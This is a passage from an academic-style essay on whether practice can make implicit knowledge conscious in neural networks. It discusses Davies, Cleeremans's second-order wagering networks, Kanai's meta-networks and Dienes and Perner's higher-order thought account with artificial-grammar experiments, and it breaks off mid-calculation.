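Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains that the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a notion of tacit knowledge in 1990 that requires more than behaviour that happens to fit a rule, but less than a rule written down inside the system. Davies's main condition is causal systematicity. If several of a system's responses follow a common pattern, a single component must be responsible for all of them.

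For example, suppose that the left light can be red or blue, and that the right light follows in either case. One network has a "red left" unit and a "blue left" unit, each with its own weight to "right next". In a second network, both colours activate a single "left" unit, with one weight to "right next". The two networks make the same predictions, but removing one weight to "right next" stops only one prediction in the first network and stops both in the second. Only the second network meets Davies's condition for tacitly knowing that right follows left.

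Davies sets two further conditions. We must be able to describe the system's inputs and outputs as meaning something, and inputs with similar meanings must share a feature that leads them to the same component. In the small network, the activity of the "left" unit is such a feature.

Davies doubted that more realistic networks would qualify. Many of them represent a thing with a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with the context. The pattern for coffee in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee", so the two may not share a single feature that leads both to the same component. Budding replies that the patterns only need to be similar for similar inputs, as they are in large language models. Her evidence includes experiments in which Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights to insert new facts, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome. The changes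 carried over to prompts with different wording, which suggests that the model had used the same component for all of them. Budding considers this evidence preliminary.

The premise that a weight represents no distal object is therefore doubtful. A weight can carry information about a regularity, can misrepresent it, and in some networks is the one component responsible for every response that fits it. But this does not support the view that strengthening a weight makes the learner conscious of the regularity. Davies's conditions do not mention awareness, and a speaker can tacitly know a grammatical rule while lacking the concepts needed to state it, so tacit knowledge can be about a regularity and still be only knowledge in the system.

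### Explicit knowledge also depends on weights

Cleeremans has a more direct reason for thinking that weights are never conscious. He writes that the knowledge in them "can never be directly available to conscious awareness and control", on the stated assumption that consciousness necessarily involves patterns of activation. He notes that the neuroscientists Dehaene and Changeux have an equivalent principle, which they call active firing.

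The assumption is plausible, since the Korsakoff patients kept what they had learned for a week and presumably were not conscious of asterisks the whole time. But people also retain knowledge they can report without being continuously conscious of it. Someone who has memorised the ten locations is not conscious of them during dreamless sleep, and can still recite them in the morning. If all long-term knowledge lies in connection weights, as it does in these models, then explicit knowledge does too.

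This seems to me the most serious problem with the argument from weights.

Being stored in weights cannot be what makes knowledge implicit, so the difference between implicit and explicit knowledge must come from the activations those weights can produce. When someone who has memorised the rule hears "What follows left?", their weights produce a pattern of activity that stands for the rule. The weight in the small network produces only "right next". The argument is correct that no weight is itself conscious, but this leaves open whether more training could give a network an activation that stands for the regularity.

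Training can produce activations that stand for properties the input does not encode. Cleeremans describes a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained in 1986 on statements about two families, one Italian and one English, such as "Maria is the wife of Roberto". Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked Maria as Italian, but under certain conditions, units inside the trained network came to respond to nationality, sex or age.

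Cleeremans and his colleagues trained a network on letter strings from an artificial grammar. The network kept a trace of its previous state, and its internal activations came to correspond almost perfectly to the points in the grammar's diagram, so at each moment it in effect represented its position in the grammar.

These networks gained new first-order representations by practising a task, so training can do more than strengthen existing predictions. However, representing one's position in a diagram is different from representing which arrows lead out of that position, and the arrows still have their effect through the weights. Cleeremans also thinks that even a stable activation that has become a face detector remains knowledge in the network, because the network does not know that it has one.

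### Whether a difference in strength can become a difference in kind

The premise about strengthening relies on a change in quantity never producing a change in kind, which is not true in general. Water cools gradually and then freezes, and Cleeremans points out that McClelland's balance-scale network learned by small steps but showed sudden, stage-like changes in performance. So a weight could in principle cross some threshold beyond which the learner would be able to report something.

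What the learner could then report would depend on what crossing the threshold triggers. Suppose the small network also has a unit that outputs the word "right" whenever "right next" passes 0.8. After eight exposures, the network would suddenly start to name the next location before the light appeared. This new ability would come entirely from strengthening one weight, but the network would be reporting only the next event. To report that right follows left, it would need an activation that represents the relation between the two lights, and strengthening the weight does not create one.

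Strengthening may still matter for consciousness. Cleeremans thinks an activation is more likely to become conscious if it is strong, lasts long enough and is distinct from other activations. A weight of 0.89 produces a stronger prediction than one of 0.67, so on his view practice makes the prediction more likely to become conscious. He does not think these properties are sufficient, because people can fail to notice even strong stimuli when they are attending to something else. In *Constructing consciousness*, a reply to O'Brien and Opie, Wolters and Phaf (1999) similarly argue that stable network states may be necessary for consciousness but are not sufficient.

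The premise that people must represent what they are conscious of is fairly safe. Unnoticed stimuli that still affect behaviour would be counterexamples to the stronger premise that representing something *is* being conscious of it, and so would a weight that represents a regularity.

### The next event, the regularity and one's own knowledge

The argument's conclusion mentions several things that a learner might or might not be conscious of, and the argument is stronger for some of them than for others.

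| What the learner is conscious of | How they might express it | What the weight from left to right contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The next event | "It will be on the right" | It activates a representation of this event |
| The regularity | "Right follows left" | It may carry information about this, but activates no representation of it |
| Their own knowledge | "I know where it will be" | It does not represent the learner's state at all |

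People can have any of these without the others. A participant may have a conscious hunch that the next asterisk will be on the right without knowing why. This could be how the volunteers who took scopolamine predicted so many locations. Someone told about the sequence before the first trial is conscious of the regularity but has no trained association yet. Native speakers judging a sentence can know that they know whether it is grammatical without knowing the rule.

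Esser and colleagues use the difference between judgement knowledge and structural knowledge to question theories that say consciousness is knowing that one knows. Such a theory may explain how learners become confident in their answers, but it does not yet explain how they discover that there is a sequence, or what the sequence is.

The argument does not work for the next event. An active "right next" unit represents the coming light, which is something in the world, and a stronger weight strengthens this activation. The expectation may well become conscious as a result, even though the weight does not. *Implicit learning shapes new conscious percepts and representations* goes further and proposes that unconscious learning mechanisms change conscious experience itself, without any need for implicit knowledge.

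The regularity, that right follows left, is a harder case. The argument succeeds for the small network, which has no activation that could stand for it. A person has concepts of left, right and order, and could combine them into that thought. But strengthening the association does not by itself combine them. That would also require a search for the pattern or some process that connects the association to those concepts.

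The argument is most convincing for a learner's knowledge of what they know. Even a weight that perfectly represented the regularity would represent a fact about lights, whereas "I know where it will be" is about the learner. That knowledge requires something in the system to represent the system's own state, though it might not require access to the weight. A process that received the activation of "right next" on many trials could learn that high values usually come before correct responses, and could use them as a sign of knowing. Cleeremans proposes a second network that learns about the first in roughly this way.

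## Cleeremans's proposal: a second network that learns about the first

Cleeremans proposes a second network that takes the first network's activity as its input and learns about that activity much as the first network learned about the lights. He built several such pairs of networks with Bert Timmermans and Antoine Pasquali to illustrate a theory he calls the radical plasticity thesis.

### Sensitivity and awareness

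Cleeremans (2008) proposes in *Consciousness* that a system has conscious experience if and only if it has learned about its own representations of the world. In his view, first-order knowledge is never conscious in itself. An earlier account by Cleeremans and Jiménez emphasised strength, stability and distinctiveness. These properties make a representation easier for the brain to learn about, but the brain still has to learn about it. *Learning to be conscious*, by Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, describes the result of this learning as being sensitive to one's own sensitivity.

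In Cleeremans's account, the brain does this by continuously and unconsciously redescribing its own activity to itself. He took the idea of redescription from Karmiloff-Smith but, unlike her, does not tie it to mastery of a task. *Learning to be conscious* proposes that the best candidates for redescription are representations of intermediate quality, which are strong enough to affect behaviour but not so strong that the behaviour has become automatic.

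Cleeremans explains the thesis with a thermostat. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested that even a thermostat might have very simple experiences, since it can be in two different states. Cleeremans disagrees. A thermostat is sensitive to temperature, but it uses that sensitivity only to switch the furnace. It does not know that it can be in different states, and it does not care whether the room is warm. Cleeremans thinks that adding a loudspeaker to announce the temperature and the thermostat's decisions would only attach one more process to the switch. The thermostat would come closer to being conscious if it had learned to prefer some temperatures to others.

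A system cares, in Cleeremans's sense, when its states have emotional value for it because of motives such as surviving or finding food. His "if and only if" statement omits this requirement, but he adds it as a proviso in the same chapter. The simulations leave it out, and he and his co-authors do not regard any of their networks as conscious. The simulations can support at most the other half of the thesis, about how a system comes to know that it knows something.

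An example from the brain is closer to the case of the two lights. The supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, is regularly active before the primary motor cortex. Cleeremans (2017), in *The Radical Plasticity Thesis*, argues that the brain does not know this merely because its synapses link the two regions. To represent the link, the brain must learn to redescribe its own activity so that another pattern of activity stands for it. The association between the two lights would presumably need to be redescribed in the same way.

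### Reading digits and betting on the answers

Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007) reported the first simulations in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*. They trained a network to recognise the ten digits. It had 20 input units for the digit's shape, 5 hidden units (units between the input and the output) and 10 output units, one for each digit. After each digit, the program copied the activations of the hidden units to a second network, which had 5 or 10 hidden units of its own and 35 output units, one for every unit in the first network. The second network's task was to reproduce the first network's whole state, including its input and output.

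Both networks learned together over 1,000 passes through the digits. The first network improved faster initially, but after 50 to 100 passes the second had reduced its error by a larger proportion, while the first still had about 40% of its original error. Cleeremans and his colleagues concluded that hidden patterns can be redescribed as soon as they are fairly stable, even before they support good performance. But the two networks' error rates are hard to compare because their tasks were different, and five of the second network's 35 outputs only had to repeat its own inputs.

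In another simulation, the second network had to judge whether the first was right. The first network had 7 input units (one for each bar of a digit on a digital watch), 100 hidden units and 10 output units. The second network received the 100 hidden activations, passed them through 100 hidden units of its own, and had two output units, one for a high wager and one for a low one.

Suppose the watch shows a 7 early in training. Three bars light up, so three input units are at 1 and the other four are at 0. Activity spreads through the hidden units to the outputs, where "7" reaches 0.5 and "1" reaches 0.6, since a 1 shares two of the three bars. So the first network answers "1". Its hidden pattern also goes to the second network, where the "high" unit reaches 0.4 and the "low" unit reaches 0.7, so the second network bets low.

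The training procedure then adjusts the weights of both networks. In the first network, this shape will now activate "7" more and "1" less. The second network shifts towards a low wager for this hidden pattern because the answer was wrong. A right answer would have shifted it towards a high wager. The second network receives only the hidden pattern and, afterwards, the wager it should have made, never the digit or the correct answer.

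Cleeremans and colleagues ran this with two settings for the size of the second network's corrections, one a million times smaller than the other, and called the two conditions low and high awareness. They counted a wager as advantageous if it was high after a correct answer or low after a wrong one. In both conditions, the wagers got worse over the first 40 passes, until only half were advantageous, the chance level, and then improved. They compare this to how people first learn something implicitly and later come to know it explicitly.

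A simpler explanation for the curve is that the second networks learned only how often the first network was right. If the first network is right on a proportion *p* of trials, always betting low is advantageous on 1 − *p* of them, and always betting high on *p*. The better of these two strategies succeeds 90% of the time when *p* is 0.1, 50% when *p* is 0.5, and 90% again when *p* is 0.9, which gives much the same curve. The second networks did bet mostly low at first and mostly high later, and they fell to chance just when the first network was getting half the digits right. To show that they could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, they would have had to do better than 50% at that point.

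### Bets by people and bets by networks

The later simulations imitate an experiment on people. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007), in *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, asked participants to bet on their own decisions in three tasks. One participant, GY, has blindsight. Because of damage to his visual cortex, he reports seeing nothing in part of his visual field, but he can guess fairly accurately what appears there. Scientific American reports that he could bet £1 or 50p after each guess and won that amount if he was right. With faint stimuli, GY was right 74% of the time but bet high on only 18% of trials, so he missed out on much of the money he could have won.

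Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, simulated all three tasks. For blindsight and artificial grammar learning, the first network learns to reproduce its input as its output. After training on grammatical strings it can reproduce new grammatical strings fairly well but not ungrammatical ones, which amounts to accepting the former and rejecting the latter. The second network has a comparator for each pair of input and output units, which computes the difference between them:

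*d<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the activation of an input unit and *y<sub>i</sub>* that of the matching output unit. If the unit for an S in third place is at 1 in the input and 0.9 in the output, the difference is 0.1, but if the output is 0.3, the difference is 0.7. Two wagering units each multiply the differences by learned weights and add them up, and the more active unit decides the bet. The first network uses its errors only to correct its weights, whereas the comparators turn these errors into activations that something else can use.

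For the blindsight task, Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 networks to locate a stimulus and to bet on their answers at the same time. They then tested the networks on the training patterns, either intact or with added noise to imitate faint stimuli.

For the grammar task, they first trained the second network on random patterns, so that it would learn to bet without learning anything about letters. They then reset the first network, kept the second network's weights fixed, and trained the first network on grammatical strings. A short training period represented implicit learning, and a long one represented explicit knowledge.

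The table compares the people and the networks. All the figures are percentages, and the last two columns follow from the published counts.

| Task | Who | Correct answers | Advantageous bets | High bets when right | High bets when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight, faint | GY | 74 | 32 | 16 | 23 |
| | Networks | 79 | 49 | 37 | 9 |
| Blindsight, clear | GY | 90 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| | Networks | 80 | 66 | 63 | 23 |
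| Grammar, implicit | People | 81 | 49 | 45 | 33 |
| | Networks | 72 | 56 | 51 | 30 |
| Grammar, explicit | People | 73 | 73 | 73 | 27 |
| | Networks | 98 | 65 | 65 | 25 |

Pasquali and colleagues consider this a good fit, because in both tasks the share of advantageous bets is near or below chance in the unaware condition and above it in the aware one. But the last two columns show that, with faint stimuli, GY was no more likely to bet high when he was right than when he was wrong, while the networks were four times as likely to bet high when they were right. By the zero-correlation criterion, the networks could distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones even in the condition meant to represent blindsight, although they were biased toward low bets.

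In *Higher order thoughts in action*, Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the model and reached the same conclusion. They acknowledge that it conflicts with the results from GY. In its defence, they cite research by Overgaard and colleagues, who gave blindsight patients a graded scale instead of two options and found that the patients could partly tell when they were right but were very cautious about saying so. If this is correct, the model may describe blindsight better than the experiment it was built to imitate.

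Others have questioned what the bets measure. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) argues that the statistical test Persaud and colleagues used cannot accommodate bets that are only partly independent of accuracy. Seth (2008), in *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness*, disputes the claim that betting measures awareness directly. As the title suggests, a bet reflects what people think of their own decision, and they might see something without being sure they judged it correctly.

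### More practice with the same observer

The explicit condition in the grammar task is the most relevant to whether practice can make knowledge accessible. Persaud and colleagues produced explicit knowledge by telling people the rules, and they showed the strings for less time so that people would not become more accurate. Pasquali and colleagues could not tell a network the rules, so they trained it for longer, and its accuracy rose from 72% to 98%. The simulation thus replaces instruction with practice, and it cannot explain how people came to bet so much better without becoming more accurate.

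The networks in this condition also bet worse than they would have by always betting high. They were right 98% of the time, so that strategy would have made 98% of their bets advantageous, but only 65% were. One reason may be that the second network had learned from the random patterns to bet high when the first network's input and output matched. They do not match when the first network correctly rejects an ungrammatical string, so the second network may then bet low on a correct answer.

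Still, one result bears directly on the question of strength. Timmermans and colleagues reran the simulation and tested the networks after every block of training. They kept the second network's weights fixed, so only the first network was learning, yet the second network became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Practice on the task was enough to improve the system's information about its own accuracy, but only because it already had a second network that could detect the improvement.

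Researchers are still developing this architecture. *MAPS*, a paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), adds a cascade model, in which units pass on partial results before they have finished. It also tests the networks in more complex environments with moving obstacles. For the grammar task, however, it again represents implicit and explicit knowledge by different amounts of training (3 and 12 passes, respectively).

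The second network's knowledge is also limited. It can indicate that an answer is probably right, but not why, so it has judgement knowledge without structural knowledge. If such a network observed someone's responses to the asterisks, it might learn to bet high whenever location 2 followed location 3, but it would not represent the fact that 2 follows 3. The comparators carry somewhat more information than the bets, because they indicate which letters the first network failed to reproduce. Most of this information is lost when the wagering units reduce it to a choice between high and low.

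The earlier network that reproduced the first network's state avoids this problem, since it represents what the first network is doing and not just how well. But it represents a momentary state, such as the shape of a 7 together with the answer "7", and not a rule that connects one state to another. The thesis requires something like this rule for the two motor regions, where a metarepresentation is supposed to stand for the link between them. Neither the digit networks nor the later wagering networks contain such a metarepresentation.

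### Where the second network's training comes from

Outside the laboratory, people rarely bet on their own perceptions, and nobody tells them afterwards what the right bet would have been, so it is unclear how a brain would train its second network.

The simulation of the third task, the Iowa gambling task, shows why the source of the training matters. Participants choose cards from four decks. Some pay modest rewards but are profitable in the long run, while others pay large rewards but impose even larger penalties. Before turning over each card, participants bet on whether it will win. They usually start choosing better decks well before they start betting well. When the experimenters repeatedly asked them about their strategy, such as how much they expected to win from ten cards of a given deck, their bets matched the quality of their choices more closely.

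The simulation has no comparators. The second network receives the first network's hidden activations, as in the digit task, and both networks learn from the outcome of each card. To imitate the effect of the questions, Pasquali and colleagues increased the size of the second network's corrections. Its bets then kept up with the first network's choices, whereas with small corrections they lagged behind. One would expect roughly this result from the size of the corrections alone, since a network that learns slowly will fall behind one that learns quickly.

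The authors do not think the second network makes the first network's knowledge available *for* the system in this case. Each card reveals whether the bet was a good one, so the second network can learn to bet by trial and error, as a person might learn to do unconsciously. The second network also depends on the same hidden pattern that produces the choice. In their view, a system has to assess its knowledge by a route independent of the one that leads to its response, as the comparators do. The 2007 wagering network also fails this standard because it read the first network's hidden units, although the 2007 paper described it as wholly independent.

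The comparators raise a different problem for a theory about learning. Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2009), in *Metacognitive Networks and Measures of Consciousness*, say that the comparisons are innate and that the network learns only how to use them for betting. But the thesis holds that the metarepresentations are learned. In 2010 they suggested, but did not simulate, that a brain might start by learning from feedback on particular tasks and gradually develop something as general as a comparator.

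As for the missing wagers, they reply that training on random patterns stands for experience with many different tasks. Once people have learned in general when to trust themselves, they do not need to learn it again for each new task. In the 2017 paper, Cleeremans answers more broadly that the brain learns from its own predictions. It constantly predicts how activity in one region will affect another, what its actions will do to the world, and how other people will react. Someone who reaches for a cup and misses it gets a correction even though nobody set a task.

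This is a more plausible way to learn than a betting game, but the simulations do not include it. Timmermans and colleagues list two limitations that prevent this. The networks compute each response in a single step, so they cannot make a prediction first, and the second network cannot influence the first.

### The regress objection

The second network has the same kinds of units and weights as the first. If the first network's knowledge is merely in the system, it is hard to see why the second's should be any different. A third network could learn about the second, but the same question would arise about the third.

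Cleeremans and colleagues raised a form of this objection themselves in 2007. They asked why a metarepresentation should be conscious if no representation is conscious in itself. They answered that metarepresentations give an agent information about its internal states, which lets it develop an understanding of how it works. In 2010 they added that a metarepresentation is itself unconscious unless a further representation is about it.

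This stops the regress, provided that an unconscious metarepresentation can make something else conscious. Cleeremans draws here on the philosopher David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory. According to this theory, a person is conscious of a light because they have a thought about their representation of it, and they need not be conscious of that thought. They would need a third network only to become conscious of the thought as well.

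Whether the answer is satisfactory depends on what it is meant to explain. If it is meant to explain access, there is no vicious regress. The second network's weights remain inaccessible, but its activation makes information about the first network available for a new purpose, betting. That is a small step towards knowledge for the system, because nothing else in these systems uses the bet, and the first network cannot change its answer when the bet is low.

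Cleeremans's proposal is a much weaker answer to the question of why knowing something should *feel* like anything. It does not explain how one unconscious state could give rise to a feeling by being about another. A simple machine can have a similar arrangement. Suppose a thermostat has a warning lamp that lights when the room stays colder than the setting for an hour. The lamp's circuit compares the result with the target and takes no part in switching the furnace, but few people would conclude that the thermostat had become aware of the cold. Cleeremans could reply that the thermostat has not learned to monitor itself and does not care about the result. But the comparators in his simulations are not learned either, and none of the networks cares about its bets. His explanation of experience therefore has to rest mostly on these two requirements, which the simulations do not test.

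### Representing a process

A more recent proposal changes what a metarepresentation is supposed to represent. Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025), in *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, build on Cleeremans's models but argue that a representation of a representation is too easy to come by. Suppose that one network, *f*, turns an input *x* into a representation *y*, and that another network, *g*, turns *y* into *z*. Then *z* represents a representation. But since

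*z* = *g*(*f*(*x*)),

it is also just a further transformation of the input, and every layer of an ordinary deep network would be a metarepresentation of the layer before it. Kanai and colleagues doubt that confidence is enough either, because ordinary networks can easily compute how probable their answers are.

They propose that a metarepresentation should instead represent *f*, the process that turns *x* into *y*. In the example of the two lights, *f* is the way activity in "left now" leads to activity in "right next". A representation of *f* would be about the association itself, and it could stay the same whether or not a light was on.

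To see whether a network could form such representations, Kanai and colleagues trained thousands of small networks on either images or sounds. They converted the sounds into pictures of how their frequencies changed over time, so the same kind of network could process both. Each network learned to compress small patches of 256 numbers into 16, using a table of 256 × 16 weights. A further network, which they call a meta-network, received only these weights as input and learned to compress each network's whole table into 16 numbers, from which it could approximately reconstruct the table. Its training set consisted of 500 networks for each of 20 categories of image or sound.

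A simple classifier used the 16 numbers to predict whether a network had been trained on images or sounds, by finding the ten most similar networks whose origin was known. It was right about all 4,100 networks in the test, including those trained on 21 categories that were new to the meta-network. When the classifier used the original weights instead, it labeled every network as visual and was right only about half the time.

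Identifying the exact category, such as images of aeroplanes, was harder. The classifier got 25.4% right with the 16 numbers and 7.85% with the original weights. Kanai and colleagues give chance as 10%, which is correct for guessing among ten categories when one knows whether the network learned from images or sounds. Guessing among all twenty would give 5%.

This proposal partly answers the objection that the second network learns whether an answer is right but not what the pattern is. A network that has learned that right follows left has different weights from one that has learned the reverse, so a metarepresentation of the process could distinguish them. However, the experiment recovered much coarser information, namely that a network had learned from sounds, but not which regularities it had found in them.

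The meta-network also needs no wagers, because it learns by reconstructing its own input. But it needed 10,000 trained networks to learn from, and it had access to all their weights. Kanai and colleagues acknowledge that one brain area cannot read the synapses of another. They suggest that a region could instead infer a process by observing its inputs and outputs.

The two lights show how this might work. A dim light after ten exposures and a full-strength light after five both gave "right next" an activation of 0.67. The activation of "left now" was 0.75 for the dim light and 1 for the full-strength light. An observer that received both activations could divide that of "right next" by that of "left now" to get the weights, 0.89 for the dim light and 0.67 for the full-strength light. So a system can have information about the strength of an association without reading the connection directly.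 The comparators of 2010 already received both the input and the output, but used them to measure error. Kanai and colleagues did not simulate a network that learns about a process in this way.

The regress objection still applies. The meta-network has its own weights, which nothing else represents, and the proposal does not explain why a representation of a process should be conscious when other representations are not. Kanai and colleagues suggest that the qualities of experience, such as the redness of red, depend on how the brain's metarepresentations of different processes relate to one another. They present this as speculation and allow that the first network's connections might be enough to produce experience without any metarepresentation.

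The biological evidence they cite fits either possibility. In experiments on newborn ferrets, researchers redirected connections from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The auditory cortex developed connections like those of the visual cortex, and the animals' behaviour suggested that they saw the stimuli rather than heard them. A region's wiring therefore seems to affect whether an experience is visual or auditory. But the wiring could do this directly, without any other part of the brain representing it. To test the proposal, researchers would need to find a region whose activity reflects how one area transforms signals on their way to another. Kanai and colleagues say it is an open question whether the human brain has such a system.

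## Dienes and Perner's proposal: representing oneself as knowing

The psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner are more specific than Cleeremans about what a metarepresentation has to represent. They think people become conscious of what they know when they represent *themselves* as knowing it. A signal that an answer is probably right, like the one in Cleeremans's wagering networks, would not be enough.

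### Being conscious of a mental state

Like Cleeremans, Dienes and Perner build on Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious when the person is conscious of being in it. In *Conscious versus unconscious learning of structure*, Dienes applies the theory to knowledge. To be conscious of a dog, a person needs a mental state about it, such as seeing it or thinking it is there. Knowing is also a mental state, so to be conscious of knowing something, a person needs another mental state about that state.

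Rosenthal adds that the higher-order thought must assert that one is in the state, and must not seem to be inferred. In *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, Dienes and Perner give the example of someone who sees the word "butter" flash up too briefly to notice it. Asked to guess the word, the person finds that "butter" comes to mind easily and concludes that they must have seen it. This thought about seeing the word does not make the seeing conscious, because the person is aware of having inferred it. The same would be true of someone who noticed their responses getting faster and concluded that they must have learned something.

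Dienes mentions that some researchers, including Block, Dulany and Seth, reject the starting point. They think a state can be conscious without the person being conscious of being in it. Someone absorbed in a film, for example, presumably has conscious experiences without thinking about having them. Dienes replies that these critics can read his "conscious knowledge" as "reflectively conscious knowledge". He concedes little about access with this reply, but he leaves open whether the theory explains experience.

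### Content, attitude and holder

"I know that this is so" has three parts: a content (that this is so), an attitude towards it (knowing, as opposed to guessing or wishing), and a holder of the attitude (I). Dienes and Perner argue that someone can have the knowledge while representing only some of these parts explicitly.

Dienes and Perner call a distinction explicit if there is a corresponding difference in whatever does the representing. Suppose a device goes into one state when a cat is in front of it and another when a dog is. The difference between cats and dogs is explicit, because the device's state differs between them. The device also indicates that *this* animal is a cat, but no part of its state stands for "this" as opposed to "that", so it represents that part of the content only implicitly.

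The same analysis applies to a participant in a grammar experiment who sees the new string MTTVX, which happens to be grammatical.

| Explicit part | In words | What remains implicit |
|---|---|---|
| A property | "Grammatical" | Which string has the property, that this is a fact, and that the person knows it |
| The whole content | "MTTVX is grammatical" | That this is a fact, and that the person knows it |
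| The content as a fact | "It is a fact that MTTVX is grammatical" | That the person knows it |
| The attitude and its holder | "I know that MTTVX is grammatical" | Nothing |

The participant forms connections while memorising strings, before reaching the first row. In a network model, the letter M might activate T through a positive weight. Dienes and Perner say that the function of this weight is to code the fact that T can follow M, although the weight does not explicitly represent it as a fact or as knowledge. They would therefore reject the premise that a weight represents nothing in the world, but agree that people are not conscious of what it represents.

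In the first row, the string has activated something like "grammatical", but nothing connects this property to the string. The participant may still answer correctly if encouraged to say whatever comes to mind. Similarly, a person who was shown the word "butter" without noticing it is more likely to name butter when asked for a milk product, even though they cannot say which word appeared.

In the second row, the participant represents the property as belonging to MTTVX. In the third, they also distinguish fact from supposition, which they must do to test hypotheses. A person who asks whether a string would be grammatical *if* T could follow M must be able to consider the rule without taking it to be true. Dienes and Perner think anything people can put into words has reached at least this stage, since people can ask whether it is true.

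The participant represents themselves as knowing only in the last row. A participant who thinks "I guess that MTTVX is grammatical" represents the content and themselves as its holder, but represents their attitude as guessing rather than knowing. Dienes and Berry raise the possibility that people sometimes describe a rule correctly while believing that they are guessing.

The third row led to a prediction that Perner found hard to believe. If people can represent an action as something to be done without representing that *they* intend it, they should be able to suppress a habit deliberately without being aware of doing so. Perner suggested that this was a reason to rethink the framework, but he and Dienes later decided that hypnosis confirmed the prediction. Some highly suggestible people, after a suggestion to leave out the number 4, count "1, 2, 3, 5" and insist that they are doing nothing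 strange. This evidence depends on taking their word for what they are aware of.

Jiménez and Cleeremans (1999) objected that the theory leaves implicit knowledge with no effects, because it attributes every observable effect to a representation that is at least minimally explicit. Perner and Dienes (1999), in *Deconstructing RTK*, replied that even a bare "cat" state has effects, since it makes a person smile where a "lion" state would make them run. More explicit knowledge makes more internal distinctions, so it can have more varied effects. The reply is convincing if "implicit knowledge" means knowledge with some implicit parts, and the cat example shows that they use the term this way.

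Smith (1999), in *Representation and knowledge are not the same thing*, objected that the theory leaves out the connection between knowledge and true reasoning. A person can hold a correct representation by luck, and many philosophers would not call that knowledge. The objection matters less for the experiments, in which participants have to be right more often than expected by chance.

### Knowing that a string fits and knowing why

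Someone who judges that MTTVX is grammatical might be relying on structural knowledge that M can start a string, that VX is an allowable pair, or that MTTVT was among the strings studied. For any piece of this knowledge to be conscious, the person would need a separate higher-order thought, such as "I know that an M can start a string". Confidence ratings and bets do not test for such a thought.

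Dienes and Scott, in *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, therefore asked people what each answer was based on. "Guess" meant that they might as well have flipped a coin, and "intuition" that they had some confidence but no idea why they were right. "Memory" meant that they remembered particular strings or parts of them, and "rules" that they had used a rule they could state if asked. Dienes and Scott take a correct guess to show that neither the judgement nor the structural knowledge is conscious. With intuition, only the judgement is conscious, and with memory or rules, both are, at least in part.

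In their first experiment, 25 volunteers copied out 18 strings, which they saw for five seconds each. Twelve people studied strings from one grammar and thirteen from another. Everyone then sorted the same 58 test strings twice. Half came from each grammar, and strings that were grammatical for one group were ungrammatical for the other, so a general liking for certain letter combinations could not have helped both groups.

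The volunteers sorted 64% of the strings correctly. They gave guess or intuition as the basis for 81% of their answers, and memory or rules for the other 19%. Among the fifteen people whose answers allowed the comparison, answers based on memory or rules were right 76% of the time and the others 65%. Guesses and intuitions were each right more often than chance. Most of the time, then, the volunteers were using knowledge of the grammar that they did not think they could describe.

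Dienes and Scott also tested whether practice turns guesses into intuitions, since people might learn to detect when they are using their knowledge while still not knowing what it is. But guesses were as common the second time through the strings as the first, and accuracy fell from 67% to 61%, which Dienes and Scott had not expected. Perhaps the ungrammatical strings had by then become familiar too.

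### Do the reported bases mean anything?

The kinds of answer went with different patterns of error, which is one reason to think people do not choose among the four options more or less arbitrarily. Reber had suggested that someone who consciously applies a partly wrong rule will make the same mistake each time. In the ten people who provided enough answers of both kinds, repeated mistakes were indeed more common, relative to mistakes made only once, when people gave memory or rules as the basis.

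In their second experiment, Dienes and Scott told some people to search for rules while studying the strings, which improved conscious structural knowledge. Producing random numbers during the test interfered with the use of this knowledge but did not affect answers based on guessing or intuition. One would expect this if people have to hold a rule in mind to apply it, whereas a learned association works whenever activation passes through it.

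Dienes also reports unpublished work by Andy Mealor, who found that people took longer over answers based on unconscious structural knowledge than over answers based on conscious structural knowledge. People also took longer when they were less confident, but the difference remained after Mealor controlled for confidence. The basis people report for their answers therefore reflects more than their confidence.

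These results support the distinction but don't show that every answer is in the right category. People only had to indicate that they *could* state a rule. Dienes considers this an advantage because people may be reluctant to state a rule that could be wrong. But someone who half remembers a pair of letters may not think of that memory as a reason and may call the answer an intuition, in which case the 81% would be too high.

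Researchers have since applied the method to other tasks. In the first experiment of *Can unconscious knowledge allow control in sequence learning?*, Fu, Dienes and Fu found that people who could control their use of judgement knowledge also said that they had it. In *Perceptual Temporal Structure Supports Rhythm Learning and Enhances Theta Oscillations*, Weng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had people press a button whenever a dot disappeared. In one experiment, the dot stayed on the screen for a repeating sequence of 200, 1000, 600, 400 and 800 milliseconds, with random durations in between. Afterwards the participants judged whether pairs of durations fitted the rhythm and gave the basis of each judgement. Their knowledge was mostly implicit.

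### From familiarity to confidence

People who do not know why a string is grammatical must have some other basis for believing that their answer is more than a guess. Scott and Dienes, in *The conscious, the unconscious, and familiarity*, propose that this basis is a feeling of familiarity. They asked participants how familiar each string felt. Strings felt more familiar if they resembled the ones from training, for example by containing fragments that had occurred often. Participants tended to call the more familiar strings grammatical, and they were most confident about strings that felt either very familiar or very unfamiliar. Familiarity predicted their judgements even when they had no confidence in them.

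But the strength of a feeling of familiarity means little by itself. On a scale from 0 to 100, a familiarity of 60 is high if most strings are around 40, and low if most are around 80. Scott and Dienes found that confidence developed during the test as people refined their knowledge of how familiarity varied between strings.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that a person calls a string grammatical if its familiarity *f* is above *m*, the average of the strings so far, and that familiarity has a standard deviation of 15. After *n* strings, the uncertainty about the average is

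15 / √*n*

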